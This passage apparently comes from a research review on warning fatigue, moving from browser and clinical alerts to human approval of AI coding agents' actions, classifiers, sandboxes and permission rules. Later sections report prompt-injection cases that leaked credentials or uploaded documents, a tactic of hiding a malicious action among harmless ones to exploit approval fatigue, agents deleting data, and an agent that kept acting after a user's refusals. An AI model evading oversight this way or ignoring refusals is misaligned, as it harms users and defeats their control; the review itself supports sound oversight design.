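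Chrome's click-through rate was also higher partly because Firefox saved people's decisions by default and Chrome did not. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a rate of 50 percent. For the same behavior, Chrome would record one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90 percent. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have caused habituation, but its rate would be higher even if they hadn't.

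Akhawe and Felt found a pattern that they attributed to warning fatigue. In Chrome, the most common certificate error was an issuer the browser didn't trust. People clicked through 82 percent of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57 percent of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would experience with particular sites. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it and have already decided what to do, whereas a warning about a certificate that has just expired surprises them.

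People may also ignore a warning because they trust the website. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11 and 25 percent from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suggested that the rate rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded something from a dangerous one, because visitors didn't believe a warning about a site they trusted. Later data from Chrome fit this explanation. People consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but on some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they had visited before.

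Technical skill doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In Firefox, Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so some of their confidence was misplaced. Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's malware warning, but the Firefox result is still a reason not to assume that engineers will read prompts more carefully than other people.

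These figures can't rule out habituation where prompts are frequent. Chrome browsers that showed certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7 in about five weeks, and those that showed malware warnings showed an average of 2.8. The students in the phone experiment saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, and an engineer may see forty prompts in an hour. Browser warnings may work fairly well partly because most people rarely see them.

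### How redesigns changed the rates

Google redesigned the certificate warning for version 37 of Chrome, and adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent. The new design used visual cues to steer people toward the safe choice. Korka and colleagues describe this technique as making the safe option more attractive and putting the unsafe one behind an "advanced" button. In a field experiment before the release, the redesign had raised adherence by nearly 30 percentage points.

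A gain of that size means the old design caused many of the bad decisions. Some of the gain may have come from the new warning's novelty, which would make it partly a recovery from habituation. But unlike a polymorphic warning, the new one looked the same every time, so novelty alone should not have a lasting effect.

A bright blue button can steer people toward a choice without helping them understand the risk, and many people still don't understand browser warnings. Highlighting one button suits certificate warnings because turning back is usually the safe choice. In an approval prompt, a bright "deny" button would steer engineers away from good repairs as well as bad ones.

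Mozilla later tried to improve people's understanding of Firefox warnings as well as their adherence to them. *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a new warning in plainer language, with a section on what the person can do about the problem. Mozilla reported that the redesign met its goals, which included stopping people from switching to another browser when they saw an error. Studies of adherence usually leave out this drawback of warnings.

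### What people say at the time

Usage data record what people did but not why. For *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. The users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, and these varied with the situation. Reeder and colleagues found no dominant problem, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions, and concluded that designers would have to fix a range of smaller misunderstandings.

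Asking people immediately avoids the memory errors that weaken later interviews, but people still can't report habituation they aren't aware of. Someone who barely looked at a warning may say, and even believe, that they ignored it because they trusted the site. The survey is therefore good evidence that other reasons are common, but weaker evidence that habituation is uncommon.

Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, used both methods to study the prompts in which websites ask to use a camera or send notifications. He analyzed data from more than 100 million Chrome installations and surveyed 25,706 people immediately after a prompt. When people had not clicked or typed on the site just before the prompt appeared, they allowed 67 percent of camera requests but only 10 percent of notification requests. They ignored or dismissed most notification requests. Most people surveyed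 gave at least one rational reason for what they did, even when they had ignored or dismissed the prompt.

Camera and notification requests appear in much the same small box, so people who responded to them differently were evidently responding to more than its appearance. Someone joining a video call needs the camera, while few people want notifications from a site they are visiting for a minute. Habituation could still contribute to the difference, because notification requests were far more common. Allowing a camera request also doesn't prove that someone read it carefully, since a person who expects the request can approve it without looking.

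### Clinicians and repeated alerts

The people in these studies were mostly browsing for themselves. Doctors and nurses are a closer comparison for engineers, because they are trained professionals whose software interrupts them at work. In earlier studies, they overrode 49 to 96 percent of prescription alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the clinician had information about the patient that the software lacked.

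Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for the high override rates. The first was that clinicians must sort through too much information, much of it useless. The second, which the researchers called desensitization, was that clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, which is close to habituation. The researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centers in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

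The number of patients or appointments clinicians had in a year made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders. However, an annual total may mainly separate full-time from part-time staff. The records didn't cover interruptions or time pressure, so the result doesn't show that people handle alerts equally well during a hectic hour.

For each additional reminder a clinician received per visit on average, the acceptance rate was 30 percent lower. Ancker and colleagues also counted repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, the acceptance rate was 10 percent lower. At that rate, a clinician with 35 percent repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 16 percent.

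A repeated reminder often concerns a decision the clinician has already made, so overriding it need not be a sign of habituation. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it. People who were simply tuning out repeated reminders would not be so consistent with their earlier decisions. Overriding reminders may also lead to more repeats. If an overridden reminder reappears at the patient's next visit, clinicians who override more reminders will see more repeats.

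Ancker and colleagues tested desensitization directly by following six newly introduced reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. It probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

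The test could easily have missed habituation. Clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so their habituation to the old ones may have generalized to the new ones from the first day. Ancker and colleagues also calculated acceptance by month, which would hide a drop over the first few showings, where the brain scans showed the steepest fall. Embi and Leonard (2012), whom they cite, did find a decline, with clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

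Clinicians' knowledge may also have affected how they responded to alerts. After adjusting for differences in their patients, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups rejected nearly all of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, so they may learn more from the alerts.

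More recent research also points to usefulness and timing. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared at that moment. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and linked frequent false alarms to slower or missing responses. It counts studies instead of pooling override rates, and monitor alarms differ from dialogs, so it supports the general concern about false alarms but gives no figure for approval prompts.

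### How earlier studies inferred habituation

To measure habituation, researchers have to compare how people respond to the same warning after seeing it different numbers of times. Vance and colleagues list seven early studies that only inferred habituation, and those studies relied on behavior that has other explanations.

People who have nothing to lose have less reason to stop at a warning, however few warnings they have seen. Schechter and colleagues (2007) showed people increasingly alarming signs that a banking website was unsafe, and most carried on. Later researchers cited this as evidence of habituation, but some of the participants were playing a role and using made-up passwords. Akhawe and Felt point out that 53 percent of all participants clicked through the final warning, compared with 36 percent of those using their own passwords.

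Being in a laboratory can also lead people to ignore a warning. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found that 80 percent of Firefox users in their laboratory study clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's website. In a survey afterwards, 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In Akhawe and Felt's field data, the clickthrough rate for a similar Firefox warning was 33 percent, though its wording had changed by then.

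Egelman and Schechter (2013) found that people who recognized a warning were more likely to disregard it. Repetition could be the cause, but people who take more risks online also see more warnings and so recognize more of them. Showing randomly chosen people the warning more often would separate the two explanations. The experiments that varied exposure leave little doubt that people habituate to warnings, but the seven older studies don't show how much of the clicking-through in ordinary life is due to habituation.

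### Matching the remedy to the cause

A designer who blames habituation for every careless click will choose the wrong remedy for some of them. Suppose an agent asks for approval before each harmless restart, and engineers have stopped reading the prompts because they have never mattered. A polymorphic design would make the engineers look again, find another harmless restart and resent the interruption. The agent should instead ask less often about safe actions. Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a certificate warning people believe to be false also makes them trust the browser less without making them safer.

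If the agent asks for approval only twice a week, always about something important, hardly anyone will habituate, and there are no false alarms left to remove. But if it shows a 300-character command full of abbreviations, engineers will still approve bad commands because they can't tell what the commands do. They need a plain description of the action, the name of the affected system and a way to check both.

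Microsoft's usable security team, in guidelines summarized by Korka and colleagues, recommends that a warning interrupt people only when necessary, explain the decision, appear only when the person can realistically make a better choice than the software, and be tested with users. Approval prompts often appear when the person can't make a better choice. For example, an engineer who knows less about a fault than the agent requesting approval can read the whole prompt and still have no basis for refusing.

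The causes also reinforce each other. False alarms supply the repetitions that lead to habituation, so removing them should help with both problems. An engineer who sensibly decides to skip a reliable agent's prompts should reconsider when the agent starts proposing riskier actions, but a habituated engineer may not notice that change if the prompts are the only sign of it.

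## How carefully people review the actions of AI coding agents

Most of the direct evidence about approval prompts comes from software developers who use coding agents. These agents write programs, test them and change files on the developer's computer, so a bad command can delete a folder or publish a password. The prompts resemble those in the outage example. One company has measured how often people refuse dangerous commands.

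### How a coding agent asks for approval

A language model decides what a coding agent does next, but a separate program, called the harness, carries out the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how this works in six popular products:

1. The developer opens a project folder and types a request, such as fixing a failing test.
2. The harness sends the request to the model, which replies with a tool call, an instruction to do one thing such as reading a file or running a command.
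3. The harness checks the call against its rules. For file operations, the rules depend mainly on where the file is. For commands, the harness compares the text with a list of patterns. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the developer.
4. If it asks, the developer sees the command and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and stop the harness asking about similar ones.
5. The harness runs an approved command and returns the result to the model, which makes its next tool call.

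The products differ mostly in the third step. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code asked by default before changing any file, whereas Codex and Cursor let the agent change files in the project folder without asking. Codex also ran commands in a sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach, and asked the developer only when a command needed to run outside it. In August 2026, Claude Code's default changed for many customers, and their new sessions let the agent change files in the project folder without asking.

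The number of tool calls sets an upper limit on the number of confirmation prompts. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a few very large sessions raised the mean to 101. One in ten sessions had 176 or more. Many of these calls would not have produced a prompt, since agents can usually read project files without asking and developers can switch prompts off.

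Zhong and colleagues counted prompts directly on 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code stopped for approval 0.9 times per task, Codex 0.4 times and Gemini 2.2, even though the test software chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. A typical session may therefore have from a few prompts to about two dozen, and a long one may have more than a hundred. The engineer's forty prompts in the outage example are well within that range.

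### One dangerous command in each session

The largest test of how people respond to these prompts appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement by Anthropic, the product's maker. In it, Anthropic explained why an automated classifier would replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

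Just 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and software to recognize as dangerous, so inattention was probably not the only reason testers approved them.

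Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### How much repetition explains

Habituation would produce a decline like this, and its size is about what one might expect. The odds of a refusal fell by a factor of roughly 3.9, compared with 3.3 for the plain dialog in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, where the number of showings rose from 1 to 20.

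But most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. If the early refusal rate of 17 percent had held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143. The decline in refusals accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4 percent.

That figure probably understates the effect of repetition. In the brain scans, activity fell most sharply at the second showing, and a tester in the "early" group may already have answered several prompts. Testers who had used a coding agent before would also have arrived somewhat habituated to such prompts. Even so, no reasonable adjustment for a few earlier prompts in the session would raise the 17 percent catch rate to a good one.

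Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not the same people early and late. If the vendor made the swap half an hour into every session, for example, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the ones who approve quickly, and they might have missed the command at any point. The classifier's flat rate suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognize, but the testers who saw them may still have been less careful to begin with.

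Random positions would remove most of this problem, but testers late in a session could still be tired, or have sensibly come to expect harmless commands. Changing the prompt's appearance for some testers would have helped separate these causes from habituation.

The test setting could explain the poor early results in several ways. The participants' own work was not at risk, which was also a problem in earlier laboratory studies, and they may have regarded approving prompts as part of the procedure. Some may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart note, and professional software testers may not read command-line instructions fluently.

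On the other hand, people who know they are being watched usually take more care, and the testers had no customer deadline to meet. The 13.6 percent figure could be too high or too low for real work. It is also an average over people who were mostly not trying to catch anything. Anthropic advises that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands during the study. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the 89 percent is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post from March, reports a false-alarm rate from a separate test, in which the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's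 employees. The post also reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Anthropic published the August study to justify a change to its own product. The change also lets customers run the agent longer without interruption, and poor results for human reviewers strengthened the case for it. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which helps, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish, and nobody has reported a replication. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) readily accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but asks for independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. The study of human reviewers also needs independent confirmation, although a result as lopsided as 143 refusals against 910 approvals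 is unlikely to reverse.

### Reading an approval rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so reflexively. The figure in its March post was 93 percent. Neither figure alone shows that users were careless, because we would also need to know how many of the proposed actions deserved approval.

Let *g* be the share of proposals that are acceptable, *a* the share of acceptable proposals that the reviewer approves, and *c* the catch rate. The approval rate *A* is then

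*A* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

If 97 percent of proposals are acceptable, a perfect reviewer (*a* = 1, *c* = 1) approves 97 percent of all proposals, and so does someone who refuses 3 percent at random without reading them. The table shows what each would do with 1,000 proposals, 30 of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Prompts approved | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every prompt correctly | 970 | 30 |
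| Refuses 3 percent at random | 970 | about 1 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 |

A 97 percent approval rate proves that reviewers are missing something only if more than 3 percent of the proposals should be refused. If 10 percent should be, reviewers would have caught at most three in ten of those. Anthropic thinks that most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands.

People may not agree on which agent actions are acceptable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares reviewers' judgments of 125 agent actions and finds only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Developers can also refuse a harmless command because they would have done the job differently.

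The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing things they want. The mix of users and prompts may also have changed, since many people now set up rules that approve common commands automatically.

Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, and habituation may be part of the reason, since plans appear less often than permission prompts and vary more.

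But a gap of this size could arise even if people read both with equal care, because a plan has many parts and one bad part is enough to send it back. If a plan has 16 steps and each has an independent 3 percent chance of being unacceptable, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39 percent. The steps in real plans aren't this uniform or independent, but the example shows why the two rates are hardly comparable.

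Plans also come at the start, when the agent has the least information about what the developer wants. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes and takes little effort, whereas refusing a command interrupts work under way. Approving a plan should also make the later commands more acceptable, because the developer has already removed the parts they disliked. And people can judge a plan in plain English more easily than a line of code. For a fair comparison, researchers would plant known mistakes in both plans and commands and measure what share people catch in each.

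The 39 percent does show that Claude Code's users, like the website visitors in Harbach's study, don't treat every request the same way.

### What developers say about their own care

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people why they approve an agent's actions, which usage figures can't show. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Survey respondents could choose several answers.

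| Respondents' description of themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Pay close attention to permissions | 70% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim requests | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |

More people said they pay close attention than said they read the requests carefully, so people seem to have described themselves more favorably when the question was more general. Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate, because it is self-reported.

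Several interviewees described reviewing prompts less carefully over time, which sounds like habituation. One worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring." Another clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. A third read and decided on each request but found this exhausting.

Developers in the same interviews gave many other reasons for reviewing less carefully. One who had three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing and just test the result. Others relaxed because the agent worked in a sandbox, where it could do little damage. About a third of respondents said that they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, which is a reasoned decision, though not necessarily a good one. But reading "horror stories" about agents had made one interviewee more cautious.

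About 77 percent of respondents said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle dozens of prompts if people notice which requests are serious. Most testers in the August study approved a command that was supposed to be clearly dangerous, which gives reason to doubt that they do. However, the study and the survey involved different people in different settings, and the survey's volunteers may have had unusually strong views about permissions.

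People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they review an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed these defects while feeling very confident, though they readily noticed a fault when the program visibly failed. They were checking finished work instead of approving commands, but the finding is still a reason not to take the 70 percent at face value.

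Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they had deliberately chosen to check its work less. One checked the system's work at first, then decided to stop once it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A visible failure can restore attention whether a person had become habituated or had come to trust the system, so we can't infer from the renewed attention which had happened.

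### Prompts that nobody can judge

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software bugs. Of these reports, 158 described real harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Agents had overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly permanent.

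The researchers traced causes to the model in 168 reports, to the harness in 218 and to the user's review in 105, with many reports counted more than once. The largest category among the 105, with 80 reports, was automatic approval. Some users had switched to "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These users saw no prompts to become habituated to, although earlier prompts may have led them to choose the setting.

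In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. Some commands were too long and tangled to follow. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, and Codex requested approval for a chain of commands that checked the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. Other commands were short but didn't show what they would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but any danger lies in the contents of that script.

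A developer could read every character of a simple command and still approve it without realizing what it would do. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead erased the user's home directory, because the command line treats that character as shorthand for the directory.

These reports can't show how often people approve harmful actions, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many accidents went unreported. Users may also be quicker to blame the software than to admit that they didn't read a prompt. The reports do establish that some approvals fail for reasons unrelated to attention. For example, making users wait five seconds before they could approve the script would not have shown them what was in it.

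In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

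Each of the four groups of 20 saw a different version of the prompt. Two versions contained the same facts, including the user's original instruction. One listed the earlier steps in the order they happened, and the other also explained in one statement how those steps led to the current request.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time (seconds) |
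|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 55% | 92% | 16 |
| Plus exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 |
| Plus the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 |

Participants judged only 12 actions, half of them unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert and little time to habituate. They still approved most of the unsafe actions when the prompt contained only a short description. More information helped a great deal. Reorganizing the same facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 8 points has a margin of error that includes zero.

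The better prompts took 33 seconds each to answer, about twice as long as the short version, so a hundred would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Few developers would keep spending that much time, so a prompt that works well 12 times might do much worse over a long session.

### Experiments with different numbers of prompts

Comparing people who see few prompts with people who see many would test the effect of repetition more directly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes fairly close to this comparison. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

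One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions and blocked 60 percent of the seven. Another group of 44 answered only 10 prompts, including the same seven, because a model had already allowed the other actions. This group blocked 54 percent of the seven. If habituation were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. A third group, whose members had set some of their own rules beforehand, averaged 11 prompts and blocked less than either of the other groups.

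This is weak evidence against habituation, because the designs differed in more than the number of prompts. People may have trusted the assistant more when they knew a model was screening its actions. Eighteen prompts is also few compared with the 50 or more that some of Anthropic's testers had answered.

The first group's 60 percent is far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling. They should have refused more than a third of the prompts, so checking them was worthwhile. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to pick out one harmful command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. As in Busse and colleagues' experiment, the rarity of harmful requests may matter as much as the number of prompts before them.

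*Oversight Has a Capacity* presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer becomes less reliable as the agent asks for approval more often. Its results depend on the assumed rate at which people tire, which nobody has measured for approval prompts. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned developers to see a dangerous command after different numbers of harmless ones.

Anthropic's method would need only small changes to do this. The vendor could randomly choose whether each tester sees the dangerous command at the 2nd, 20th or 60th prompt, and give everyone enough work to reach it. Keeping the proportion of harmful commands the same but spacing the prompts further apart for some testers would help separate the effects of repetition and rarity.

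## Reducing the number of approval prompts

When a tool asks for approval less often, an engineer sees fewer repeated prompts and has more time to recover from habituation between them. The engineer can also spend longer on each one. 20 minutes a day allows 30 seconds for each of 40 prompts, but only 3 seconds for each of 400. And if the tool stops asking about harmless actions, a larger share of the remaining prompts are for actions that should be refused, so engineers have more reason to read them.

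Reducing the number of prompts requires a rule or a program to select which actions run without approval. If it classifies a harmful action as routine, nobody gets the chance to refuse it.

### When a filter reduces harm

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 routine actions and 100 harmful ones over several months. A filter approves 9,000 of the routine actions without a prompt, but also 20 of the harmful ones. The engineer now sees 1,080 prompts instead of 10,100, and the share that should be refused rises from 1 to 7 percent.

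Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the filter lets through, *c*₀ the engineer's catch rate without the filter and *c*₁ the catch rate on the prompts that remain. Without the filter, a share 1 − *c*₀ of the harmful actions go ahead. With it, the share is 1 − (1 − *m*) × *c*₁. The filter therefore reduces harm only if

(1 − *m*) × *c*₁ > *c*₀

With *m* at 20 percent, the catch rate has to rise by more than a quarter.

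| Catch rate without filter | Harmful actions that go ahead, no filter | With filter, same catch rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 96 | 6% |
| 17% | 83 | 86 | 21% |
| 60% | 40 | 52 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 | 28 | impossible |

An engineer who approves almost everything has little to lose from the filter, but one who already catches more than 80 percent of harmful actions can only do worse with it. Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent late in it. If the filter kept an engineer at 17 percent instead of 5, the number of harmful actions that go ahead would fall from 95 to 86 of every 100.

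The formula assumes that the engineer would have caught the filter's misses as often as other harmful actions. This may make filters look worse than they are, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the same trade-off. In one version, a simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to 20 percent. When the software refers every action to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous actions go ahead, compared with 42 percent when it refers only 64 percent of actions, even though the software then approves some dangerous actions itself. The gain depends on the assumed rate of fatigue and on the test actions, about two-thirds of which needed a person's approval or an outright block. Real agents propose mostly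 harmless actions, so a real filter could remove more prompts.

In the same simulation, an attacker exploits fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action gets through 40 percent of the time if the software refers 88 percent of routine actions for approval, and never if it refers 26 percent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to try to induce approval fatigue.

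### Standing permission rules

Most coding agents let users write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for a type of action. A rule that allows one exact command, such as running a code formatter, can remove dozens of prompts at little risk.

Many users write much broader rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The announcement does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given the agent almost unlimited freedom to run commands.

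Sixty-two percent of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users removed their prompts without adding another safeguard, so the realistic alternative to automated review is often no review.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that only two of the 21 products it surveyed offered any way to narrow those permissions again. The paper attributes a July 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

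A tool could instead learn rules from what people usually approve, but it would also learn from their careless approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and argue that tools should not treat it as a settled preference. A team could avoid this problem by writing the rules when nobody is waiting for a command to run, and by basing each rule on what the action can damage.

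An agent can often get around a rule that forbids an action by reaching the same goal another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

### Isolated environments

A sandbox removes prompts by limiting the damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder. Internet traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved sites. The user sees a prompt when the agent tries to go beyond these limits. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

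According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. Anthropic does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Those prompts should be more worth reading, since each one marks an attempt to leave the sandbox. But 82 percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment, and they could also become more willing to approve requests to leave it.

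Unlike a reviewer, a sandbox can stop a harmful action without identifying it as harmful. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into running Claude Code with instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action had no basis for blocking it. A sandbox that hid the credentials and blocked unknown sites would have prevented the theft.

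Sandboxes can fail too. In another Anthropic product, hidden instructions in a file caused the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the connection because it went to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to reach. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that an agent can still damage code in a project folder it can change. Some work can't be done in a sandbox, such as restarting live servers, because the agent must have access to them.

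### Approval of a whole plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. A related approach is to check the work at a few chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where those points should be. They weighed the time a person spends on each check against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. Checking every step wastes time on correct work, while checking only at the end can mean starting again because of one early error. In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

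This experiment supports well-placed checks, but it does not show that fewer checks are better. The preferred design had more prompts than the baseline, which had only one check at the end, and nobody in the comparison approved every step. The model is also based on the assumption that the agent can redo its work, but redoing work would not recover a database if the agent had deleted the only copy.

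Plan approval is also limited because an agent may do things the plan did not mention. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. A harness could compare each command with the approved plan and prompt the user only when a command departs from it. Recognizing a departure takes judgment, though, so this would require automated review.

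### Automated review

In automated review, a second model checks the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" is an example. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the agent can read files without review, and can also make edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo. Most other actions go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence its decision.

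The classifier works in two stages. A fast check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one reconsiders only what the fast check flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the fast check alone stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the slower check cut the first rate to 0.4 percent but raised the second to 17 percent, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

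When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the user sees few prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft argues for a larger human role, with software referring higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer.

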